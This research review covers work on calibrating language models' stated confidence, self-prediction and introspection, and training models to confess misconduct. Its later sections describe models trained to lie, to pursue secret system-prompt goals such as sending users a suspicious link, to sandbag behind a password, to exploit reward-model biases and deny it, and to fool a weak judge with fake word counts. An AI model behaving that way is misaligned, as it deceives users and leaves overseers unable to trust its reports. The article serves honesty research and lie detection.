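They tested the model on two new kinds of problem. On problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the average squared error of its stated confidence was 22.0 (in percentage terms), compared with 34.1 for a baseline that always stated the same confidence. On multiplication and division, the model and the baseline scored about the same, at 15.5 and 15.3. The model's stated confidence was also too low on the problems with several right answers. It had partly learned how often GPT-3 was right in the training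 data, where median accuracy was 21%, compared with 65% on these problems.

GPT-3 might just have learned which problems look hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a small statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The small model did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division, with an error of 17.7 against 12.7, but almost as well on problems with several right answers, with 29.7 against 29.0. Visible difficulty therefore explains only part of GPT-3's result.

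Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, computed a separate label for each question. Their models, built at Anthropic, answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training file got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", so the prediction with the lowest loss was two thirds. The model predicted this before answering, through an extra output added to the network. Early trials in which the model wrote its prediction as a percentage had improved results less than the team hoped.

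Even a label for a single question can mislead. Owain Evans gave the team the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will answer correctly about three quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

The team trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and then on trivia and three other tasks. The ranking score below is the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a question it can answer than to one it can't, so random guessing scores 0.5. For squared error, lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

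| | Ranking, trained on trivia | Squared error, trained on trivia | Ranking, trained on four tasks | Squared error, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

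After training on trivia, the model's predictions distinguished the arithmetic problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but its percentages were wrong. On story completion, it predicted failure on almost every item, and its squared error was much worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Training on a task fixed the predictions for that task. On school mathematics, which the team kept out of both training sets, broader training changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

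The predictions responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to make these predictions only on questions without added text.

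Those experiments are four years old, and today's models are far more capable, but their stated confidence is still not reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 frontier models by asking them how sure they were. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

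### A reward for an honest percentage

Labels in a fixed file go out of date as the model improves. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring each new answer together with the confidence stated for it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1.

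Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it loses 0.3² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 1.0, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. Stating 0.5 costs 0.25. For an answer with probability p of being right,

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

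and the model controls the second term by choosing q. That term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true success rate.

The first term is also zero when p is 0, so a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues criticize earlier methods for this. The point for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.49 for the 70% answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

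Other penalties can break this balance. With the logarithmic penalty, which is common in forecasting, the model still scores best on any given answer by reporting its true confidence. But for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the penalty averages about 0.69, more than the average of 0.5 points the model gets for correctness. The model would then score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

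The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
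|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL for correctness, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RL for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

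The method was less impressive on mathematics. It reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best-calibrated version started with SFT on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a different model, had written the analyses of uncertainty. That version's accuracy on other datasets fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect forgetting, as in the experiments on new facts.

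New kinds of question were a problem, as they had been in 2022. An error of 0.21 means stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

Later work reports similar gains. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes another RL method that improved calibration in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration gave low confidence for most of its wrong answers. The paper argues that the pretrained model already contained the signal and that training made the model better at putting it into words. Lin and colleagues had found some evidence for this in 2022, when GPT-3 became almost as well calibrated from 50 examples in its prompt as from fine-tuning on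 thousands.

### The checker behind the percentage

The confidence in this reward describes the model, but c comes from outside it. If the model graded its own answers, it could mark every one correct, state 100% confidence and get the full reward each time. Grading by a vote among its repeated answers would be harder to exploit, but a model that always repeats the myth about coughing and heart attacks would learn to be certain of it.

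Even with a reference answer, the model learns to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. Damani and colleagues checked answers to the two-paragraph questions by exact string match. If such a checker rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is always right will learn to report 90% confidence.

### Predicting an answer without giving it

Questions about a model's own behaviour need no separate reference answer, because what the model actually does is the correct answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical outputs. In one example, the model had to give the second character of what it would write if asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers got the label by giving the model the original phrase in a separate conversation and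 recording its most likely output. The model could not write out any reasoning before answering the hypothetical question.

They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such examples from six datasets, then asked it the same kinds of question about its output on six other datasets. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

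So models can learn to predict themselves, but they might do so without privileged access. For example, records of a model's behaviour might show that it usually continues number sequences with an even number, and anyone could learn this from them. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of records of the first model's behaviour. If the records account for all of the first model's success, an equally capable second model should predict the first model's behaviour just as well. If the first model predicts better, that suggests it has something that isn't in the records.

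The first model might also lead because it is a better learner. To rule this out, they ran the comparison in both directions.

| Model whose behaviour they tested | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

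Further results support the idea that the models used something beyond the records. The training labels gave only each model's most likely output, but the trained models also learned how likely that output was. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On such tests, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own records. When a different model was trained on Llama's records, the gap was still 21.3 points.

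After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its outputs had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The predictions had therefore partly adjusted to the change, whereas a list of questions to refuse goes out of date when a model changes.

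### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Early layers of the network might compute "Fuji", and later layers might then extract the "u". This would explain why models failed when the output was long, since a network may be able to produce one word internally before it answers, but probably not a whole story. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

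The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when the researchers trained models on a more useful question, whether they would be swayed by a hint or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o reached 76.5% using only records of Llama's behaviour. GPT-3.5's advantage on the original tasks was only 0.8 points, and training on self-prediction did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

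The second-model test gives weak results for confidence too. Kadavath and colleagues had already worried that a model might learn how hard a question is for everyone. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave itself an average 46.3% chance of being right on the questions only it could answer, and 40.8% on those only Model B could answer. Model B gave itself 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on Model A's. Both models were more confident on the questions they could answer, but by only 6 or 7 points.

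They also trained each model on both sets of records. To predict Model B's successes, starting from B worked better than starting from A, with ranking scores of 0.872 and 0.846. For Model A's successes, the starting model made no difference. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with five model families and sizes from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Because fine-tuning might hide private knowledge, it also tested models with no training for the task. These models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of other models.

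A developer who only wants accurate confidence on familiar questions may not need the model to have privileged access, since the labels work however the model learns them. Privileged access matters more when users ask about something the records don't cover, because a model with access to the relevant internal state could still report it, while an outside observer would have to guess.

### Explaining internal computations

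In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has privileged access to what happens inside it. They experimented on a model and trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one task, they took some of the model's internal activity while it read "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while the model read "Paris is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether this would change the model's answer, and to what. In another task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to an exam question, and the copy had to predict what would happen if they removed it.

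| Exact predictions about Qwen3 8B | Inserted activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained to explain itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen3 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen reported that removing the hint would change its answer on only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the hint mattered in about half. Training made its reports far more accurate, and Qwen did better than Llama on both tasks. By contrast, Binder and colleagues found that the second model did just as well on hints and follow-up questions.

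In the team's main task, the model had to describe a feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears with a certain kind of text, such as city names. An automated procedure ran Llama 3.1 8B on many texts and chose the description that best predicted where each feature was active. Explainer models then received the feature itself as input, in place of a word, and learned to write the description.

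Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it described its own features. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3 on the same features, and the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, which is not significantly different from Llama 3.1 8B's score. On a harder test that used the network's full activity at one point instead of a single feature, the two Llama 8B models scored 49.7 and 49.3, and Qwen scored 21.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6, or 33.8 if the team first taught it to translate the smaller model's activity into its own format.

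Every explainer received the same internal activity, so the feature results don't fit the usual idea of private access. The small Llama models were better at interpreting that activity, probably because they represent things in similar ways. A close relative could interpret it as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues also found that similarity between two models' internal activity predicted how well one could explain the other.

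Similarity still has practical value. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on its own features, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Descriptions are expensive to produce, so a developer who needs an explainer should start from the model being explained or a similar one. The researchers kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, so the model is not, strictly speaking, explaining itself.

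### Privileged access or similarity

Similarity may explain Binder and colleagues' results too. If two models usually give the same answers, each can predict the other by working out its own answer. Llama is more similar to itself than any other model is, so it should predict itself best even if it has no special means of examining itself. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models that behaved differently, which would widen the gap between how well a model predicts itself and how well another model predicts it.

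*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. After controlling for how similar two models' predictions were, the study found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the other model's. But the study did not train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models had also done poorly before training.

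*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts. But it does not treat the results as evidence that models are aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model that simulates its answer uses information that the prompt alone doesn't contain, but need not represent anything about how it reached that answer. In its tests, a linear classifier given only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model.

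A model's report of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is, can merely look like introspection. In an experiment described in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature afterward, whatever the real setting was. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as accurately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that such reports may come from general reasoning about how language models behave.

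There is also contrary evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its behaviour help a different model predict that behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other model families, even when the other explainers were stronger. Some of the models could have drawn on their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. Since the other explainers came from different families, part of the advantage could still come from the explainer being similar to the model it explains.

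Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, moved the test closer to ordinary use. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, a short function called randomNum(max, min) returns numbers from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2, but Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

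Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such edits into yes-or-no questions and trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it changed it by 15 points or less. The trained models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on exam questions with planted hints, which they had not seen in training. Earlier work on hints had found narrower generalization. The paper cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

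Better predictions alone don't show that a model has privileged access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues call the task "self-explanation" without implying such access. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to predict the effects of the edits from the transcript alone, and then with three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions.

Researchers can test privileged access more directly by changing a model's internal state without changing the text, since an observer who sees only the text has no evidence of the change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, describes such an experiment by Lindsey. He added a pattern associated with writing in capitals to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials, the model named the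 concept.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals, in a setting where researchers can verify whether the report depends on the signal. A model could otherwise learn to give the right report without using the signal, and ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal this. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access before such training, but it proposes testing this by training a different model to predict the original model's responses, much as Binder and colleagues did.

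## Teaching a model to report its own misconduct

Researchers who train a model to predict its own answers can get the labels by running it. For questions about misconduct, a run supplies only part of the label. Suppose a model tells a user that the mayor was Smith when it was Jones, and the user asks whether that answer was honest. The transcript shows the wrong name, but not whether the model could recall "Jones" and wrote "Smith" anyway, was guessing, or had learned the wrong name from its training text. The correct reply could be "I lied", "I guessed" or "I believed it", and the person writing the training example can't tell which is true.

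Confessions are the hardest data of this kind to write by hand because the writer has to know both what the model did and whether the model internally represented it as wrong. If the training data contains confessions to things the model never did, the model learns to apologize when asked about its honesty.

If the confessions used for training mention only faults that anyone can see in the text, they will be true, but the model could learn to produce them by reading its answer as a stranger would. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) calls the remedy information asymmetry, meaning that whoever writes the confessions must have information that a reader of the output lacks. Otherwise, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to predict what such a reader would write. A research report by Dietz with the same title describes this failure as learning to "guess the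 teacher's password". A model that has learned only this can still be a useful reviewer, but any other model could do the same job.

### Errors made on purpose

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, avoided the problem by training the model to make errors. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Every question appears twice in the training file, once with each answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant honestly replies yes or no. They trained GPT-4.1 on both assistant turns, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. Afterwards it answered 39% of new questions of this kind wrongly, and 96% of its reports on whether an answer was true were correct.

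The researchers then gave the model four long tasks. In each, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a second goal and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model was a tutor that had to send the user a suspicious link. In another, it booked travel and had to choose American Airlines even though its flights cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user.

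They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden goals that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. A perfect score is 1. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted anything. The trained model scored 0.98, and it claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of the conversations where it had none. Under longer questioning, it gave between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while ordinary GPT-4.1 gave none. The trained model pursued the hidden goals about as often as before.

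That is a surprisingly large effect for 770 short exchanges about school facts, and two variations on the training show what it depends on. In the first, Li and colleagues used the same file but trained only on the second turn, so the wrong answers were just text in the conversation. The model became much worse at admitting hidden goals on two of the four tasks and gave no details on any of them, probably because GPT-4.1 already reported correctly on such answers about 99% of the time and had almost nothing to learn from the examples. In the second, they trained it only to give wrong answers, with no confessions, and that figure fell to 72% (guessing would give 50%). The full training therefore seems to create some dishonesty and then correct it.

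The other variation used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. In one file the admissions followed the facts, so the model said that the answer it believed was false and that one it thought was false was true, and most of the effect disappeared. In a second file the admissions followed the model's beliefs, and much of the effect came back. For factual questions, a reference answer keeps the model's errors out of the training data, but here it produces the wrong label, because "No, my answer was false" is correct about the world but misdescribes a model that believed its answer.

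The results provide less evidence about self-knowledge. The model could read the secret goal in its prompt, and it described the goal whether or not it had achieved it. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced, it detected hidden goals almost as well, although it recovered fewer details. To confess, the model also had to disobey its system prompt. In a separate test where the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. The researchers think this decline probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

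### Finding lies to train against

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested honesty training on a wider range of lies in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They assembled five settings in which Claude models often lie, and in each they looked for evidence that the model knew its statements were false.

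| Setting | What the model hides | Evidence that it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | The right answer, when the user hints at misusing it | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Its full ability in mathematics | Solves the problems when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | An instruction written in a simple cipher | Follows the instruction |
| Hidden objective | A drive to exploit the biases of reward models | Hints at it if researchers write the start of its reply |
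| MASK | A fact that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny | States the fact when nothing pushes it to lie |

The first and last settings used ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other three used models that researchers had trained to lie or hold back.

The honesty training used different situations. In half the examples, a system prompt told the model to mislead people, for instance by playing down dangerous car faults, and a user asked whether it had any deceptive goals. In the other half, the model had already told a driver that grinding brakes were nothing to worry about, and the driver asked whether that advice was honest. In both cases, the model was trained to admit the deception frankly.

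This training raised the average honesty rate over the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that put the model into an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. With both the training and the prompt, the rate was close to 80% or higher on harm pressure, the secret constraint and MASK. The hidden objective was the hardest to bring out: honesty training reached 36% and prompting only 10%.

Part of the rise could come from how the researchers chose the questions. For the harm-pressure setting, they kept only questions that Claude got wrong when the user hinted at harm, so its honesty rate started at zero and could only rise. Any further training might also make a model unlearn lying, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty training clearly did better than these controls.

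None of the training examples contained the facts that the models were lying about, so the additional true answers must have come from what the models already knew. The lying models' judgments of quoted statements also support this conclusion. The models gave a lie a higher suspicion score than a truthful statement 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and honesty training raised this to 88%.

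The evidence is weaker for the password lock, because a model trained to fail without the password might believe its own wrong solutions. The team let this model continue the conversation by itself after each solution. It reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. A developer who trained on those reports would often be teaching the model to confess to errors it hadn't made.

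*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that the models researchers use to test lie detectors often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they assert. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. According to a post about the paper, the team examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the supposed beliefs. A safer way to label a lie is to ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Anthropic did this for part of a collection of about 200,000 examples.

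### A separate report with its own reward

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate "honest-only" persona that would know everything the assistant knew without sharing its tendency to lie. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it made the ordinary assistant more honest too. This approach worked no better than training the assistant directly.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar attempt with reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, whenever a system message asks for one after an answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have met, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer met each of them, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score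 doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

The confession judge isn't told what the model really did. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that training should still favor honesty, because honesty is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of faking a solution well enough to get the reward, so faking is the better policy for the answer. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest admission earns more when the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should accept it that often, because the model can point to the exact place where it tricked the test.

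This reasoning applies to faults that the model knows about and can demonstrate. It doesn't help when a model mistakenly believes that Smith was the mayor. According to OpenAI, confessions mostly failed in cases like this, when the model found the instructions ambiguous or didn't realize it had made a mistake. The judge must also ask for evidence, since one that accepted every admission would reward false confessions as much as true ones. Model judges have biases, and a developer would need to check specifically for a tendency to accept admissions without evidence.

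One experiment tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The prompts asked for text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter from a chef that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after a sentence of some other length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failed answers. The same judge graded the confessions, yet the share of failures that the model admitted rose to nearly 100%. Its reports were also mostly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it hadn't just learned to admit failure every time.

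On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If the model broke instructions in one case out of five, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

The figure also doesn't show how much the training contributed. Boaz Barak has said GPT-5 Thinking already confesses quite well without it. In a follow-up analysis with a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues had another model sort confessions into five categories, from admitting that the bad behaviour broke an instruction to denying that it happened. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it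 had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

Results varied between tests, and on one they seemed to get worse. That test measured sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, and the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. A reader could find the wrong answers without help, but only the model might have been able to explain why it gave them.

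### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

Sam Marks, who worked on the Anthropic study, argues that honesty training helps only when the model would otherwise have lied. In his example, a model that already says an elephant is larger than a mouse won't become more honest from training on that answer, because its loss is already low. His main evidence is the experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on admissions alone. The model was already honest about those answers, and the training did little.

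By this argument, OpenAI's training should not have made the model more honest either, because nothing in its training tasks specifically encouraged lying in confessions. Marks first suspected that the model had learned to satisfy one particular judge. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the tests used a different judge prompt than training did. The test judge checked whether the confession mentioned a specific kind of bad behaviour, such as deliberately answering incorrectly. Marks accepted the correction. Wu acknowledged that the training might favour longer confessions, which would give the test judge more chances to find an admission. He also said that false admissions had increased slightly on some tests.

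Wu's team then examined the model's failed confessions from before training and found no intentional omissions. This supports Marks on the main point, because if the model wasn't hiding anything on these tests to begin with, the improvement can't have come from hiding less. Marks thinks the trained model is probably just more thorough.

Barak agreed that the team hadn't chosen tests that would tempt the model to confess dishonestly. He is more interested in scaling the method up than in training a model to lie in its confessions and then removing the lies. The judge needs no true labels, so the team can add confessions to all of its ordinary training tasks instead of building special traps. Barak expects larger runs to show whether the method works. Marks replied that a convincing test still needs a setting in which the model without confession training confesses dishonestly.

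Wu thought the word-counting experiment might meet this condition, since the model began to deceive the judge without being trained to, much as it might in commercial training. But the team hadn't repeated the run without confession training. Wu expected a model trained that way to admit fewer of its failures over time, while Marks did not expect its admissions to decline. Without that comparison, the rise to nearly 100% can't settle their disagreement.

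Wu also argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems right for someone who wants to know whether a letter has the correct word counts. It is less reassuring for an auditor looking for a hidden goal, because a model can report small failures thoroughly and still conceal the goal.

### Two prompts for one task

Dietz and colleagues designed their data so that the writer of a confession would know more than a reader could learn from the answer alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first writes a task and two system prompts for it. If the task is to give feedback on a user's essay, one prompt might be neutral and the other might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model under study answers under each prompt. Claude then reads both answers, knowing which prompt led to which, and writes the confession, which is the review the model ought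 to give of its own answer and ends in PASS or FAIL. Warm feedback on a weak essay could be a mistake or flattery, and it is hard to tell which from one answer. If the warmth appears only with the biased prompt, Claude has good reason to call it flattery.

The team then kept only examples in which the model had made the mistake itself and was aware of it, and in which the mistake was identifiable but not obvious from the prompt or the answer. Awareness is the hardest criterion to check, because the comparison can show that a prompt changed the answer, but Claude still has to infer whether the model recognized the change as wrong.

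A LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, is active only while the model writes the review, so training the adapter cannot change the model's answers. This avoids a problem with self-report fine-tuning, which made GPT-4.1 give wrong answers on purpose.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favoured answers that give a country's population in parentheses. Half of the test answers exploited these biases.

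| | Faulty answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model, untrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter trained on data from the original Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter trained on data from the subject model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues argue that an outsider could not have recognized the biases from the answers, because the biases were fictional, and that the adapter must therefore have drawn on knowledge inside the subject model. Many of the adapter's reviews named the bias, and some cited the fictional Oxford study that the subject had learned about in training. When the team switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about bad habits, it often listed the biases, including asking German speakers for tips. This is better evidence that the information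 came from inside the model, because the adapter had no answer to read. But the subject had also learned that these biases exist, so it may have been recalling facts about reward models rather than observing its own conduct.

The original Llama's 72.2% doesn't show how well an outsider could do, because that model had only a prompt while the subject had special training. *Ablating Split Personality Training*, by a member of the same team, gave the original Llama the same training. It then did as well as the subject model on the held-out test data, although it had never learned to exploit the biases. Apparently, the out-of-place population figures were enough for it to recognize the biased answers. But it described the faults differently. It used the word "reward" in 0.5% of its reviews, compared with 10.8% for the subject, and more often criticized the answer for padding or for satisfying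 the letter of a request.

The ablation also simplified the method. A plain follow-up question from the user worked as well as telling the model that it had a new personality. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked at 95.2% after one and a half passes through the data, compared with 92.9% after four passes with the original format. Removing the written review and training only on PASS or FAIL gave 93.2%. The resulting classifier needs little compute and, after training on general examples of bad behaviour, can detect a kind of cheating absent from its training data. The ablation's author adds that the cheating in this benchmark is fairly obvious, and that access to the model's own knowledge might still matter on harder tests.

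Dietz and colleagues had tried to measure that access using Gemma 3 12B. They mismatched the prompts and answers, pairing biased prompts with answers written under neutral ones, and the reverse. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma adapter trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's. Gemma can't know why Qwen wrote an answer, so the team attributed the 4.5 points to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This split assumes that surface clues matter equally in both sets of answers, and the team calls it approximate.

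They also tested whether an adapter trained on some kinds of misconduct could report others. It generally could, but it was very bad at reporting invented statistics unless its training included them. The researchers suggest that a flattering or manipulative answer involves knowingly acting against the user's interests, whereas a model may produce a false figure without representing it as false.

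If they are right, the exception covers fabrication, the most common fault in this area. A model that makes up a mayor's name may not know that the name is false, in which case a developer who trains it to say "I invented that" is teaching it a fact it had no way of knowing. Asking the model the same question many times would probably reveal more than asking it to confess.

### The model's own conduct and the confessor's words

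Even with these four designs, the evidence for on-policy data is mixed. Dietz and colleagues list on-policy mistakes as a requirement, since a model that trains on another model's mistakes might learn to admit to things it didn't do. But their adapter scored 96.0% whether its data came from the subject model or from the original Llama.

The team removed the four topics closest to the test, including reward hacking and sycophancy, from the subject's own data, leaving seven topics and 1,961 examples. The data from the original Llama had 3,153 examples. The subject's own data did equally well with fewer and less relevant examples, which could count slightly in its favour. But the team trained each version only once, and both scores were so high that a real difference would have been hard to see. The original Llama is also very closely related to the subject, and data from an unrelated model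 might have done worse.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It studies two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. Nobody trained them to lie for an experiment, which avoids part of the problem that Cooney and colleagues describe.

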